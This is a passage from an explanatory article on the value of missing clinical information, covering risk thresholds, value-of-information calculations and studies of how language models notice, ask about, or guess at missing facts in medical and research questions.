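- **Treating without asking** gains (0.114 − 0.10) × B, or about 0.014B.
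- **Asking first** gains nothing in the 70% of cases without a family history, because the patient goes untreated. In the other 30% it gains (0.269 − 0.10) × B, so the average gain is about 0.051B.

Learning the family history is worth the difference, about 0.037B, before subtracting the burden of getting it. With a threshold of 10%, the side effects of treatment do 0.1B of harm, so the family history is worth getting if the burden is less than about 37% of that harm. A phone call to a birth relative would probably meet that standard, but an invasive test might not.

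The next table adds three other cases, all with a 10% threshold. The last two are invented. In one, the risk is either 9.8% or 10.4%, with equal probability, depending on a missing postcode. In the other, the patient has a 5% chance of having an inherited condition that would raise their risk from 4% to 60%.

| Missing fact | Decision without it | Same-decision probability | Value of information |
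|---|---|---|---|
| Family history | Treat | 0.30 | 0.037B |
| Blood pressure of the 55-year-old | Don't treat | 0.57 | 0.009B |
| Postcode | Treat | 0.50 | 0.001B |
| Inherited condition | Don't treat | 0.95 | 0.025B |

Learning the postcode has a 50% chance of reversing the decision, but it hardly matters because the two choices are almost equally good. Testing for the inherited condition probably wouldn't change the decision, yet it is worth 25 times as much as learning the postcode, because the rare patient who has the condition would otherwise miss a very valuable treatment. A doctor who can ask only one question should therefore choose the one with the highest value of information. Researchers have used the same principle to select questions for language models.

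Real tests are harder to value than these examples. NICE reviewed two trials that calculated women's FRAX risk and invited those above a threshold for a scan. Over five years, the programmes prevented an estimated 2 fragility fractures per 1,000 women compared with usual care, but the plausible range was from 12 fewer to 8 more. In a more favourable economic analysis of one of the trials, screening cost £68 more per woman and gained 0.024 years of healthy life. That is £2,772 per year gained, which is low by the standards of the National Health Service. Both results reflect a whole programme, including how many women attended and took their drugs, so they don't isolate the value of the scan.

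### One patient at two thresholds

The 60-year-old smoker from the previous section has a SCORE2 risk of 11.2%, but the three single-figure estimates made without her measurements were between 7.7% and 8.5%. If the threshold is 5%, those errors don't change the decision, because her true risk and all three estimates are above it. About 95% of the drawn risks are also above 5%, so her same-decision probability is about 0.95. If the threshold is 10%, all three estimates lead to the wrong decision, because they are below it and her true risk is above it.

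European guidelines have used both figures. The European Society of Cardiology's 2021 prevention guideline classed people aged 50 to 69 as high risk from 5% and very high risk from 10%. Its 2025 lipid update starts the high-risk category at 10% and the very-high-risk category at 20%, at any age. Under the older categories, this woman was at least at high risk with or without the measurements. Under the newer ones, she is at moderate risk using the estimates and high risk using the measurements. The change in thresholds alone means that the missing measurements now affect whether she is classed as high risk.

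Her example also shows that a decision can be wrong even when its same-decision probability is high, since most of the draws would have fallen on the wrong side of a 10% threshold.

### Inputs that matter only together

Checking missing inputs one at a time can fail when there are several. Suppose a patient's risk is 0.3% with neither of two risk factors, 3% with one and 25% with both. Each factor is present in 30% of similar patients, independently of the other. If both inputs are missing, the average risk is 3.7%, so a doctor with a 10% threshold doesn't treat. Learning that either factor is present would raise the average risk only to 9.6%, so neither input alone would change the decision, but learning that both are present would raise the risk to 25%, and the doctor would treat.

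Learning that the patient has one of the factors raises the average risk only to 9.6%, and learning that the patient lacks it lowers the risk, so neither answer changes the decision. Learning about either factor alone is therefore worth nothing, and a program that tested the inputs separately would report that neither matters. But the patient has a 9% chance of having both factors, in which case treatment would be worth 0.15B, so learning both answers is worth 0.0135B. That is more than the blood pressure reading is worth in the earlier table.

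Decision analysts call the one-at-a-time approach myopic. An exact calculation would consider every set of missing facts, but the number of sets grows as fast as the number of pattern submodels. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (1991) gives an approximation for yes-or-no diagnoses. It converts each piece of evidence into a weight, the logarithm of how much more likely that evidence is if the disease is present than if it is absent. If the pieces are independent given the diagnosis, their weights add up, and the doctor should treat if the total is above a fixed value. The total of many weights roughly follows a bell curve, so a program can estimate the chance that it will exceed that value without listing every combination.

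A risk calculator that draws all the missing inputs jointly avoids the worst of this problem. It can count how many draws would change the decision, and if almost none would, the doctor can stop asking. If many would, the calculator still has to work out which missing inputs cause the change, and some may be useful to know only in combination.

### Unclear and personal thresholds

All of these methods require a threshold, which differs between guidelines. According to *An overview of the use of the fracture risk assessment tool (FRAX)*, guidelines in the United States and Canada use a fixed FRAX threshold of 20%. A 60-year-old woman with a risk of 16% would qualify for treatment without a scan under NOGG's rule, but not under a fixed 20% threshold. In the second case, a scan that showed weak bones could make her eligible.

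Sometimes it isn't clear what a threshold means. Osteoporosis tablets became so cheap that a NICE appraisal found them cost-effective from a fracture risk of 1%. *State of the art in osteoporosis risk assessment and treatment* reports that some payers read this as the risk at which doctors should treat. At that threshold, almost every older woman would qualify whatever her bone density, so the bone density scan would appear not to matter. NICE later removed the figure, after Britain's drug regulator objected that it encouraged use beyond the evidence.

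Patients also differ in how much they mind side effects, daily tablets or the disease itself. Someone who minds the treatment more has a higher personal threshold. For the adopted patient, the importance of the family history varies accordingly:

| Patient's threshold | Decision without the answer | Same-decision probability | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Treat | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10% | Treat | 0.3 | 0.037B |
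| 20% | Don't treat | 0.7 | 0.021B |
| 30% | Don't treat | 1.0 | 0 |

A patient who would accept treatment at a risk of 3%, or refuse it at 30%, doesn't need to trace their birth family for this decision. A calculator can't determine a patient's threshold, the lowest risk at which they would accept treatment, but it could report the range of thresholds for which the missing fact matters, here 4.7% to 26.9%. The doctor and patient would then need to agree only on whether the patient's threshold is in that range.

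Deciding by a risk threshold, even a known one, means assuming that treatment helps everyone with the same risk equally. The NICE committee pointed out that people can reach the same fracture risk through different risk factors, and that treatment may not counteract all of them equally well. A drug that strengthens bone may do more for a woman with low bone density than for one who has normal bones but often falls. A bone density scan could therefore change the right decision without changing a woman's estimated risk, so a check based on risk alone could miss that the scan matters.

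## What language models do when information is missing

People who ask a language model for advice choose which facts to mention, and they often leave out one that matters. A clear question can still be underspecified, meaning that it omits facts needed to answer it. The model may not notice the gap, or may notice it without working out which fact is missing. It may also answer instead of asking, stop asking too soon, or state a guess as confidently as an answer based on complete facts. Researchers have tested for all of these failures, mostly with medical questions. Models change quickly, so the results may not hold for models newer than those tested.

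### Noticing the gap

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, May 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on 861 questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. It measured how often each model gave specific guidance when it should have asked for more information, expressed uncertainty or told the person to seek care. The rate ranged from 21% of questions for GPT-5.4 to 45% for DeepSeek R1.

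The models answered too soon much more often when questions lacked context but didn't sound dangerous. GPT-5.4 did so 73% of the time and DeepSeek R1 96%. For example, when someone described recurrent hand tremors and little else, Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes and interim advice before recommending follow-up care.

When a question lacked context but sounded urgent, the five models answered too soon only 5% to 36% of the time. They may not have been any better at noticing missing facts in those cases, since "Go to the emergency department" is often a good answer to an alarming message whatever the missing facts are.

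Models can often recognise that information is missing when asked to look for it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models frequently identified ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but overwhelmingly answered such questions directly when not asked to judge them. Giving the models relevant documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification. An ambiguous question has several possible meanings, which is different from a clear question with a fact missing, but in both cases models may well fail to act on a problem they can recognise.

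Deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long reports, have a similar weakness. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first studied what people leave out of their queries, using 203 cases in which three junior researchers had reworded a query after seeing an agent's answer. In 176 of them, the final version added information, most often the scope of the question, such as a time period or a population.

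Wen and colleagues then removed details like these from benchmark queries and gave both versions to DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools. All three agents usually answered the shortened query without indicating that anything was missing, and their reports met fewer of the full query's requirements. Two of the agents cited sources, and these supported their claims about as well as they did with the full query. A reader could therefore check every citation without discovering that the report answered a different question from the one they had in mind.

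### Clinical scores with missing inputs

A missing fact doesn't always prevent a firm answer. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell when one does, using 16 clinical scores with fixed thresholds. One of them, CHADS₂, estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. A score of two or more means high risk.

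A patient who has had a stroke scores as high risk even if their blood pressure is unknown. But a 76-year-old with no heart failure, diabetes or previous stroke has one point, so the result depends on their blood pressure. If it is unknown, the correct answer is "unable to determine". Checking whether a missing input could change the result is the same as calculating the risk at that input's lowest and highest possible values.

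The table gives the share of correct answers for four of the eight models, in a study from February 2026.

| Model | All inputs known | Inputs missing, result settled | Inputs missing, result open | Result open, with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 85% | 11% | 57% |
| o3-pro | 100% | 97% | 34% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97% | 93% | 57% | 60% |

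Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 gave a definite verdict on 89% of the cases that the known facts didn't settle. The researchers tested each model only on scores it had explained correctly, so ignorance of the scores wasn't the reason. Each percentage rests on about 30 cases, so small differences between models mean little.

A physician classified 125 errors that the eight models made while reasoning step by step. In 102 of them (82%), the model assumed a plausible value for the missing item and based its conclusion on that value. Many risk calculators use the same method, called single-value imputation. In another 18, the model gave no verdict or a more severe one because the item was missing.

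Asking for more caution mostly traded errors on open cases for errors on settled ones. Llama 4 Maverick got 64% of the open cases right with the basic prompt, and 86% when the researchers told it to reason step by step and to choose "unable to determine" if uncertain. But its accuracy on settled cases fell from 81% to 62%. The second prompt made the model more reluctant to answer in general, and no better at telling open cases from settled ones.

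In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) measured how much harm a default assumption can do, using 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six clinical scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 read the notes, and a program then counted every unmentioned finding as normal. This put 8.5% of patients in a lower risk category than their true one. The rate could differ in ordinary notes, because half of the cases were designed so that the note didn't determine the category.

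That figure measures the harm the rule does, not how often models adopt it. When Haiku could mark findings as present, absent or unknown, it wrongly marked an unmentioned finding as absent only about once in 45 cases. A model that can answer "unknown" may therefore do much better than one that must give a verdict.

Real notes may leave out more than synthetic ones. Vera Zúñiga also examined 584 published case reports and found that only 52% contained enough information to determine the patient's risk category. For HEART, a chest pain score, only 13% did. Counting unmentioned findings as normal gave the right category for 69% of the reports.

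### Assumptions about the user

In a conversation, the missing facts are often about the person asking, such as their age, sex or income. *DAIQ* (2025) tested whether models would infer these facts from neutral questions, like what to know before going on a cruise. One model judged that the person asking about the cruise was highly educated, because they were looking for information. Human annotators typically decline to guess in such cases. But the models were asked to guess, so the results don't show that they silently do so when giving advice.

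Wen and colleagues have more direct evidence that models fill gaps during ordinary work. When they removed a query's scope, a larger share of the agents' search terms came from outside the user's query, earlier searches and the documents already found. The researchers suggest that the agents had learned these terms in training. If so, an agent that isn't told which country or age group the user means may search for one that was common in its training data.

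Details that seem irrelevant can also change a language model's advice. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Gourabathina and colleagues in which changing the tone, sentence structure or demographic details of patients' messages shifted treatment recommendations by 7–9% on average.

Like mean imputation, a default assumption about the user does the most harm to people who differ from it in a way that matters.

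### Identifying the missing facts

A model that notices a gap still has to work out which facts would fill it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, test these abilities separately with MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems released in August 2026. The problems cover five domains:

- **Logic:** prove or disprove a statement from rules and known facts.
- **Mathematics:** solve grade-school problems with some quantities hidden.
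- **Biology:** predict the outcome of a network of genes that switch each other on and off.
- **Medicine:** follow a diagnostic pathway from a clinical guideline or textbook, with the last few findings hidden.
- **General knowledge:** play 20 Questions.

In every domain except 20 Questions, each problem has a number k, the smallest number of missing facts that together determine the answer, whatever they turn out to be. For example, the patient in the previous section has two possible risk factors and needs treatment only if both are present. Here k is 2 because learning that one factor is present leaves the decision open, even though learning that one is absent would settle it.

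MT-InfoSeek builds on *QuestBench* (2025), in which every problem lacks just one fact, so one question is enough. In March 2025, o1-preview chose the right question for 98% of the equation problems but only 50% of the logic problems and 42% of the planning problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly for 95%, 30% and 8%.

Huang and colleagues tested models including GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and several versions of Qwen3, first asking them how many facts were missing from the logic problems. The models almost always detected that something was missing, answering "none" for only 0.6% of the problems, but they tended to underestimate the number. When two facts were missing, their answers were too low more than four times as often as they were too high, and on average fewer than half of their answers were correct.

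The researchers then asked the models which facts were missing. No model chose exactly the right set more than 40% of the time when two facts were missing, or more than 20% of the time when three were. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little. The models solved the logic problems when given the missing values, so their difficulty was in identifying which facts they needed.

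Models that mentioned relevant missing facts in their written reasoning on the first turn were more likely to gather enough information in the end, but general remarks that information was missing barely predicted this. A model that writes "more details would help" may therefore not have identified which details it needs.

### Asking for them

Good questions from a model matter most to people who don't know which facts are relevant. Yun and colleagues report that models in a 2026 study by Bean and colleagues did worse on medical questions when members of the public used them, probably because the queries were vague or incomplete. We can't tell from the drop alone whether people left out facts, the models failed to ask for them, or people misunderstood the advice.

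*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a study of laypeople who used AI for their own health questions, argues that automated tests may overestimate how much models help, because the tests are designed as if users know what context to share. A test question taken from a medical exam includes the relevant facts because a doctor selected them.

A survey cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026) found that 41% of people who get health information from AI said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. *CARE-Bench* tests how well models advise such people on what care they need and how soon. For some messages, the correct response is to ask for the missing information and give brief safety precautions. In one reply to a dizzy user, the necessary question came only at the end, where someone who was actively dizzy could easily miss it.

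As of October 2026, language models differed a lot in how readily they asked for missing information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra on the same 200 cases, made by revealing 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence about each of 50 synthetic patients. In each case, a model could make a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of evidence or refer the patient to a clinician. The three models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the cases. With a quarter of the evidence, Qwen asked for more 80% of the time. With three quarters, Gemini made a diagnosis 92% of the time.

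Asking for missing information helps only if the answer is useful. Yang and Wu compared evidence that Qwen chose with evidence picked at random from the same patient's record. Qwen made a diagnosis in 68% of cases after seeing the evidence it chose and in 57% after seeing random evidence, a difference that could be due to chance. Its choices didn't reliably lead to more correct diagnoses either.

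Claude Opus 5.5 did considerably better in Vera Zúñiga's September 2026 test, where it could question a simulated clinician about the missing inputs to a clinical score. It asked roughly one question per case, and 9.5% of its questions were about inputs that couldn't change the patient's risk category. Asking about every missing input would have taken 1.78 questions per case, and 48% of those questions would have been irrelevant. The task may explain part of the difference between the two studies, because Claude had a complete list of inputs to choose from and fixed rules that determined which ones mattered.

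The order of the questions can matter too. In MT-InfoSeek's medical problems, an early finding determines what is relevant next. For example, a patient with acute pelvic pain needs a different examination from one with chronic pelvic pain. Models that asked in the wrong order gave fewer correct final answers, even when they gathered every necessary fact. Giving models the full text of the diagnostic pathways raised their accuracy considerably but didn't eliminate their errors.

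### Stopping at the right time

A model can give the right answer without gathering enough information to support it. Suppose it asks the patient with two possible risk factors about only one of them, is told "yes" and advises against treatment. The advice is correct for the 70% of such patients who don't have the other factor, but the model still stopped asking questions too early.

Huang and colleagues therefore measure final sufficiency, which is whether the facts a model has gathered determine the answer, regardless of the answer it gives. By this measure the advice in the example always fails, because it rests on one fact when the decision needs two. The researchers also pose each problem with every possible hidden answer, so a model can't score well by always guessing the most likely one.

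The models often stopped asking questions before the gathered facts determined the answer, and their performance fell as k rose. In logic problems with two or three missing facts, conversations with an off-target first question but a useful second one reached sufficiency almost as often as those with a useful first question. The gap was 5 percentage points or less for 12 of 14 models. As k increased, the models that did best were increasingly those that kept asking questions for longer. The correlation between a model's number of turns and its final sufficiency rose from 0.19 to 0.66.

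Early stopping also causes wrong diagnoses. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) examined wrong diagnoses that nine models submitted before they had enough evidence. When the researchers showed each model the evidence it would have seen if it had continued, the correct diagnosis became its top choice in 49% to 78% of these cases, depending on the model. Many of the errors therefore came from stopping too soon rather than from a lack of medical knowledge.

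The timing of the question may be part of the problem. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) revealed cases to models in stages and put the diagnostic question either first or last. Accuracy fell when the question came first, mainly because models answered too early, and largely recovered when it came last. Some models gave a diagnosis before they had any information about the patient. Newer commercial models did this less often (5.9% of the time for GPT-5-mini and 3.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6). In real conversations, people usually ask their question in the first message, which is the harder condition.

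In Vera Zúñiga's test, Claude Opus 5.5 answered too soon in 0.2% of cases when the simulated clinician always answered correctly, except when asked for test results that weren't available yet. The rate rose to 2.7% when the clinician sometimes didn't know or gave a wrong answer. Both rates are far lower than those for earlier models on other tests, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the model, because Claude could run a calculator and knew exactly which inputs the score used. People asking for everyday advice don't provide a calculator or a list of the inputs needed.

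A model can also keep asking for information for too long. After Yang and Wu had revealed all the evidence, Qwen still asked for more in half the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. Asking wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the models had no indication that nothing was left. But a patient with nothing more to add would face another question while still waiting for advice.

### Lowering confidence

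If a missing fact can't be found, a model can still give its best answer with less confidence. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested this in August with 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They asked five models to answer each question and rate their confidence, once without a warning and three times with increasingly strong warnings that the clinical information might be incomplete.

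GPT-5 got 82% to 84% of the questions right with or without the warnings, and its average confidence stayed between 80% and 81%. GPT-4o's confidence fell only from 91% to 90%. The researchers had added the warnings without removing anything from the questions, so the models had as much information as before. The researchers see the results as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but a model that checked the question and found it complete would have been right to ignore the warning.

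In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which then counted as correct. GPT-4o chose it 38% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 37%, Mistral 7B 24%, GPT-5 19% and Llama 3 16%. GPT-5 usually picked a wrong answer, but its average confidence fell to 69%. It was wrong with high confidence (80% or more) on 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 83% for Llama 3. GPT-5's confidence ratings therefore reflected some uncertainty even when it didn't decline to answer.

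Removing the correct option withholds no facts about the patient. The question still contains everything needed to reach the diagnosis, so a good doctor would work it out and notice that it wasn't on the list. The accurate response would be "none of the above". "Insufficient information" is strictly false, and asking the patient questions wouldn't help. If the researchers had instead deleted the patient's key symptom, several diagnoses might have been possible, and asking about symptoms could have identified the right one.

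Handler and colleagues also removed the correct option from some exam questions and told the models they could abstain. The table compares how often each model picked a wrong option anyway with how often it answered too soon on HealthBench. The results suggest that the two tests measure different things.

| Model | Picked an option after the correct one was removed (MedQA exam questions) | Answered too soon (HealthBench) |
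|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 21% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 24% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 25% |

Of the five models, Gemini did best on altered exam questions that lacked the right option, but second worst in the health conversations. A high abstention rate on such questions is therefore poor evidence that a model will ask a patient for a missing fact.

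A model can also signal doubt by stating its assumptions. This lets the user correct them, but it doesn't improve the answer itself. When the deep research agents recognised a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions that Wen and colleagues tested, reports lost more quality when the agents had recognised the gap than when they hadn't. This is probably because agents tend to recognise the gaps that are hardest to fill by guessing.

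### Why guessing can pay

Exam-style grading rewards guessing. A correct answer usually earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. On a question with four options, even a random guess earns 0.25 points on average, so a model that never abstains gets the best score. If each wrong answer instead cost w points, a guess with a probability p of being right would earn on average

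p − (1 − p)w

which is above zero only if p is greater than w / (1 + w). With a penalty of four points, a model should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. This is the same calculation as the treatment threshold H / (H + N), with the penalty as the harm and the point for a correct answer as the benefit.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues suggest that training has a similar effect. Models learn mainly from tasks that have a correct answer, so they get little practice at recognising when there isn't enough information to give one.

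Conversational tests can reward guessing too if they score only the final answer. In MediQ, models can question a patient before making a diagnosis. Huang and colleagues report that a model with 30 billion parameters got 60% to 70% of cases right from the initial, incomplete information, without asking any questions. MedCalc-Bench, a standard test of medical calculations, treats findings that a note doesn't mention as absent or normal, so a model that points out the gap may miss a mark it would have got by making the same assumption.

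Developers also train models on ratings of their replies, and these ratings may favour direct answers. A rater who judges a single reply can see at once that a full answer is useful, but can't see the benefit of a clarifying question, which appears only after the user has replied and the model has given better advice. If raters prefer answers for this reason, training on their ratings will make models ask less often.

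AI judges, which developers and researchers increasingly use in place of human raters, can be too lenient in this way. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four of them with a panel of the study's author and two clinicians. The panel considered 23 of 50 replies inappropriate. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each approved 16 of those 23, Gemini 3.5 Flash approved 12 and Grok 4.3 approved 10. The judges rarely made the opposite mistake, rejecting between one and four of the 27 replies the panel considered appropriate. In one example, the researchers cut off the second half of a user's message about mild postpartum depression, and GPT-5.5 responded with a detailed three-month treatment plan without mentioning that anything might be missing.

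Handler and colleagues also used AI judges for their HealthBench results. The judges agreed closely with one another, but they could all have been too lenient. If so, the models answered too soon even more often than reported.

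## Ways for a language model to answer with incomplete information

A language model that lacks a fact has much the same choices as a risk calculator with an empty field. It can ask for the fact, state an assumption, give a conditional answer (one with different conclusions for different values of the fact), give a range, answer only part of the question, or decline. The table pairs each choice with its closest counterpart in a calculator.

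| Reply | Counterpart in a risk calculator | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | A mandatory field | The fact could change the advice, the user can supply it, and waiting does no harm |
| Answer under a stated assumption | Imputation that shows the filled-in value | One value is much more likely than the others, and mistakes are easy to correct |
| Give a conditional answer | Separate risks for "yes" and "no", as for the adopted patient's family history | A few possible values lead to different advice, and the user can find out which one applies |
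| Give a range | Multiple imputation | The answer is a number, and the range is narrow enough to act on |
| Answer only the supported part | A smaller formula, or MDCalc's partial results | Part of the question doesn't depend on the missing fact |
| Decline | Withholding the estimate | Nobody can supply the fact, and a wrong answer could do serious harm |

A model can also assume a value without saying so. This corresponds to silent imputation in risk calculators, such as when QRISK fills a blank cholesterol field with an average. The user then can't tell which fact to correct.

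### Choosing a reply

Before asking the user, a model should check whether it can find the fact elsewhere. Wen and colleagues want research agents to distinguish facts that more searching could find from facts that only the user knows. A search can find the statin threshold in the user's country, for example, but not the user's blood pressure.

In the same tests, agents' reports lost much less quality when the query left out a preference, such as the report's format, than when it left out the scope, such as the country or period. A model can therefore usually choose a format, but it should be more careful about assuming a country.

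Conditional answers, like pattern submodels, multiply quickly: three missing yes-or-no facts have eight combinations. A useful answer therefore mentions only the facts that would change its conclusion. The format of *CondAmbigQA* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous questions, helps with this by giving each reading of a question its own entry and keeping the preconditions separate from the answer.

A range can be accurate but too wide to use. In *The use of imputation in clinical decision support systems*, clinicians found a program's filled-in values reasonable but thought the resulting intervals were too wide for reliable decisions.

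Tests of language models don't always distinguish between these replies. When a question is underspecified, *AbstentionBench* (2025) accepts either a clarifying question or an answer that covers several possibilities. It counts only a single answer with no caveat as a failure.

### Letting the user check

The best reply also depends on what the user can find out. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026) studied 73 skin cancer patients who practised dressing a mock wound with help from a voice assistant operated by a researcher. Of the 160 questions that needed a response, 67 (42%) depended on facts about the patient's situation that the written procedure couldn't supply, such as what the patient was holding.

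The researchers, one of them a medical professional, then wrote reference replies using only the text of each conversation. When a fact was missing, they usually described the object so the patient could identify it (36 replies). More rarely, they gave a criterion or condition the patient could check (5) or asked a question (4). For example, one patient held up a packet and asked whether it was the Vaseline. Claude Haiku 4.5, which couldn't see the packet, said yes. The researchers' reply was that the Vaseline is in a labelled packet.

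A short conditional answer like this works without another turn of conversation because the patient can look at the packet. It wouldn't work if the answer depended on something the patient can't observe, such as whether a wound is infected under the skin.

Telling models to reply this way helps only partly. Bali and colleagues instructed six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, not to assume facts they couldn't see and to offer descriptions, criteria or questions instead. The models still made errors in 47.5% of their replies on average, although some of those errors were plain medical mistakes.

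### Measuring how much an answer depends on a missing fact

A model can estimate how much a missing fact matters by answering the question several times with different values filled in. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, introduced an early version of this method. It has three steps:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question, each of which fills the gap differently.
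2. A model answers each clarified question several times.
3. A program measures how much the answers differ between clarifications.

The measure uses entropy, which is zero when one answer is certain and one bit when two answers are equally likely. Total uncertainty splits into two parts:

entropy of all answers combined = disagreement between clarifications + average entropy within each clarification

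Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen, and the two possible clarifications are "I take no other medicines" and "I take warfarin" (a blood thinner). The model answers yes 90% of the time with the first clarification and 10% with the second. Across both, half the answers are yes, so the total entropy is 1 bit. The average entropy within a clarification is 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits from disagreement between the clarifications. The answer depends heavily on what else the person takes, so the model should ask about that or give a conditional answer.

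A model with no information about ibuprofen might answer yes half the time, whichever medicines the user takes. The total would again be 1 bit, but the disagreement would be zero. Asking the user which medicines they take wouldn't help, so the model would need to look up ibuprofen.

Multiple imputation works in much the same way. Each clarification is like one drawn value, and disagreement between clarifications is like the spread of risks across draws. But imputation draws its values from a distribution fitted to patients' records, while the clarifications are a language model's guesses about what might be missing.

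The quality of the guesses limits how well the method works. Hou and colleagues tested it with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions, some of them ambiguous. It ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one 72% of the time with clarifications written by GPT-4, and 90% of the time with clarifications written by people. The other methods did so about 55% of the time. Current models probably write better clarifications, but the method still can't detect that an answer depends on a fact no clarification mentions. It also measures how the model's answers change, not how the right answer changes. If a model wrongly answers that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin under every clarification, the measured disagreement will be zero.

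### Choosing a question by expected information gain

A model that decides to ask still has to choose a question. One common rule is to pick the question with the highest expected information gain:

expected information gain = entropy now − average entropy after the answer

For example, eight equally likely diagnoses have an entropy of 3 bits. If four of them cause a fever, asking about fever leaves four diagnoses either way, so the gain is 1 bit. If only one of the eight causes a rash, asking about a rash gains 0.54 bits on average, because the answer will usually be no and leave seven diagnoses.

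Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, built a program that applies this rule between the user and a language model. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of links between diagnoses and symptoms, and works as follows:

1. It finds the user's symptoms in the graph and retrieves up to eight diagnoses linked to them, all with equal weight.
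2. It selects the symptom with the highest expected information gain.
3. GPT-5.5 turns that symptom into a question.
4. The program removes every diagnosis that doesn't fit the user's answer.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until one diagnosis is left, no further question would help, or it has asked five questions.

The program then passes the original message, the answers and the remaining diagnoses to the language model that writes the reply. If the answers support neither one diagnosis nor a group of related ones, it abstains.

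The researchers tested this on 1,034 cases from synthetic patient records, with about half of the symptoms hidden. With the program's help, five language models put the right diagnosis first in 58% to 71% of cases. Without it, they did so in at most 11%, whether they answered directly or rephrased the question first.

That gap overstates the benefit. The test required the exact name of the diagnosis, and always answering "viral sinusitis" would have scored 29%. The program supplied candidate names from its graph, while the unaided models probably had to find the right wording themselves. When any diagnosis in the same group of disease codes counted as correct, the scores were 79% to 81% with the program and 27% to 46% without it. This is still a large improvement, but the unaided models weren't allowed to ask any questions. The test therefore shows that the hidden symptoms were useful, but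 not that this rule chooses better questions than a language model would.

The simulated patients also answered every question correctly. The program permanently removes a diagnosis after one mismatch, so a single wrong answer can eliminate the correct diagnosis. If real patients answered each question correctly 90% of the time, all five answers would be correct in only 59% of conversations.

A second test was to decide whether a food was safe for someone with an undisclosed health condition. The program asked an average of about six yes-or-no questions, and as many as eleven. An open question such as "Do you have any health conditions or allergies?" might have got the same information in one turn. The program improved accuracy for all five models, but in this test the unaided models had already been told the person's condition, so the improvement must have come from the program's food data,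 not its questions.

### InfoGatherer

Giving every diagnosis the same starting weight treats ignorance as if it were evidence that all of them are equally likely. *INFOGATHERER* (2026) describes a system that uses Dempster–Shafer theory to represent ignorance separately. Ordinary probability divides belief among single diagnoses, but this method can also assign belief to a group of diagnoses without dividing it among them.

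Suppose a user has a cough and the possible causes are flu, COVID and an allergy. A medical text suggests that such a cough may mean flu or COVID. The system might assign 0.6 of its belief to the group "flu or COVID" and leave 0.4 on "any of the three". The user then reports a loss of smell, which the system treats as 0.8 support for COVID, with 0.2 left on "any of the three". To combine the two pieces of evidence, it multiplies their weights and keeps the diagnoses that both allow:

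- COVID alone: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.80
- flu or COVID: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
- any of the three: 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08

To get a single figure for COVID, the system divides each group's belief equally among its members, which gives 0.80 + 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.89. It answers once a figure reaches 0.85, so it would stop here. If no figure gets that high within 15 turns, it abstains.

A language model reads the relevant documents and assigns these beliefs. The system then chooses questions in two stages, first to reduce the belief assigned to groups of diagnoses and then to distinguish between the diagnoses that remain plausible.

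The researchers tested the system on 1,273 medical exam questions and 211 legal ones, after moving some of the facts into a list that only a simulated user could see. The table gives the results with GPT-5-nano.

| Method | Medical: correct | Medical: turns | Legal: correct | Legal: turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides when to ask and when to answer | 41.6% | 2.1 | 17.1% | 2.6 |
| Ask until the model reports enough confidence | 59.1% | 10.7 | 27.2% | 9.4 |
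| Simulate possible answers before asking | 63.8% | 7.6 | 32.8% | 4.9 |
| Same system with ordinary probabilities | 67.5% | 8.3 | 61.3% | 6.2 |
| Full system | 69.3% | 7.4 | 66.5% | 5.9 |

Most of the improvement remains when ordinary probabilities replace the belief groups, so it comes mainly from using documents and tracking possible answers explicitly. The legal results may also make the system look better than it is. Each legal question has four options, so random guessing would get 25% right, and two of the competing methods scored about 25% or less.

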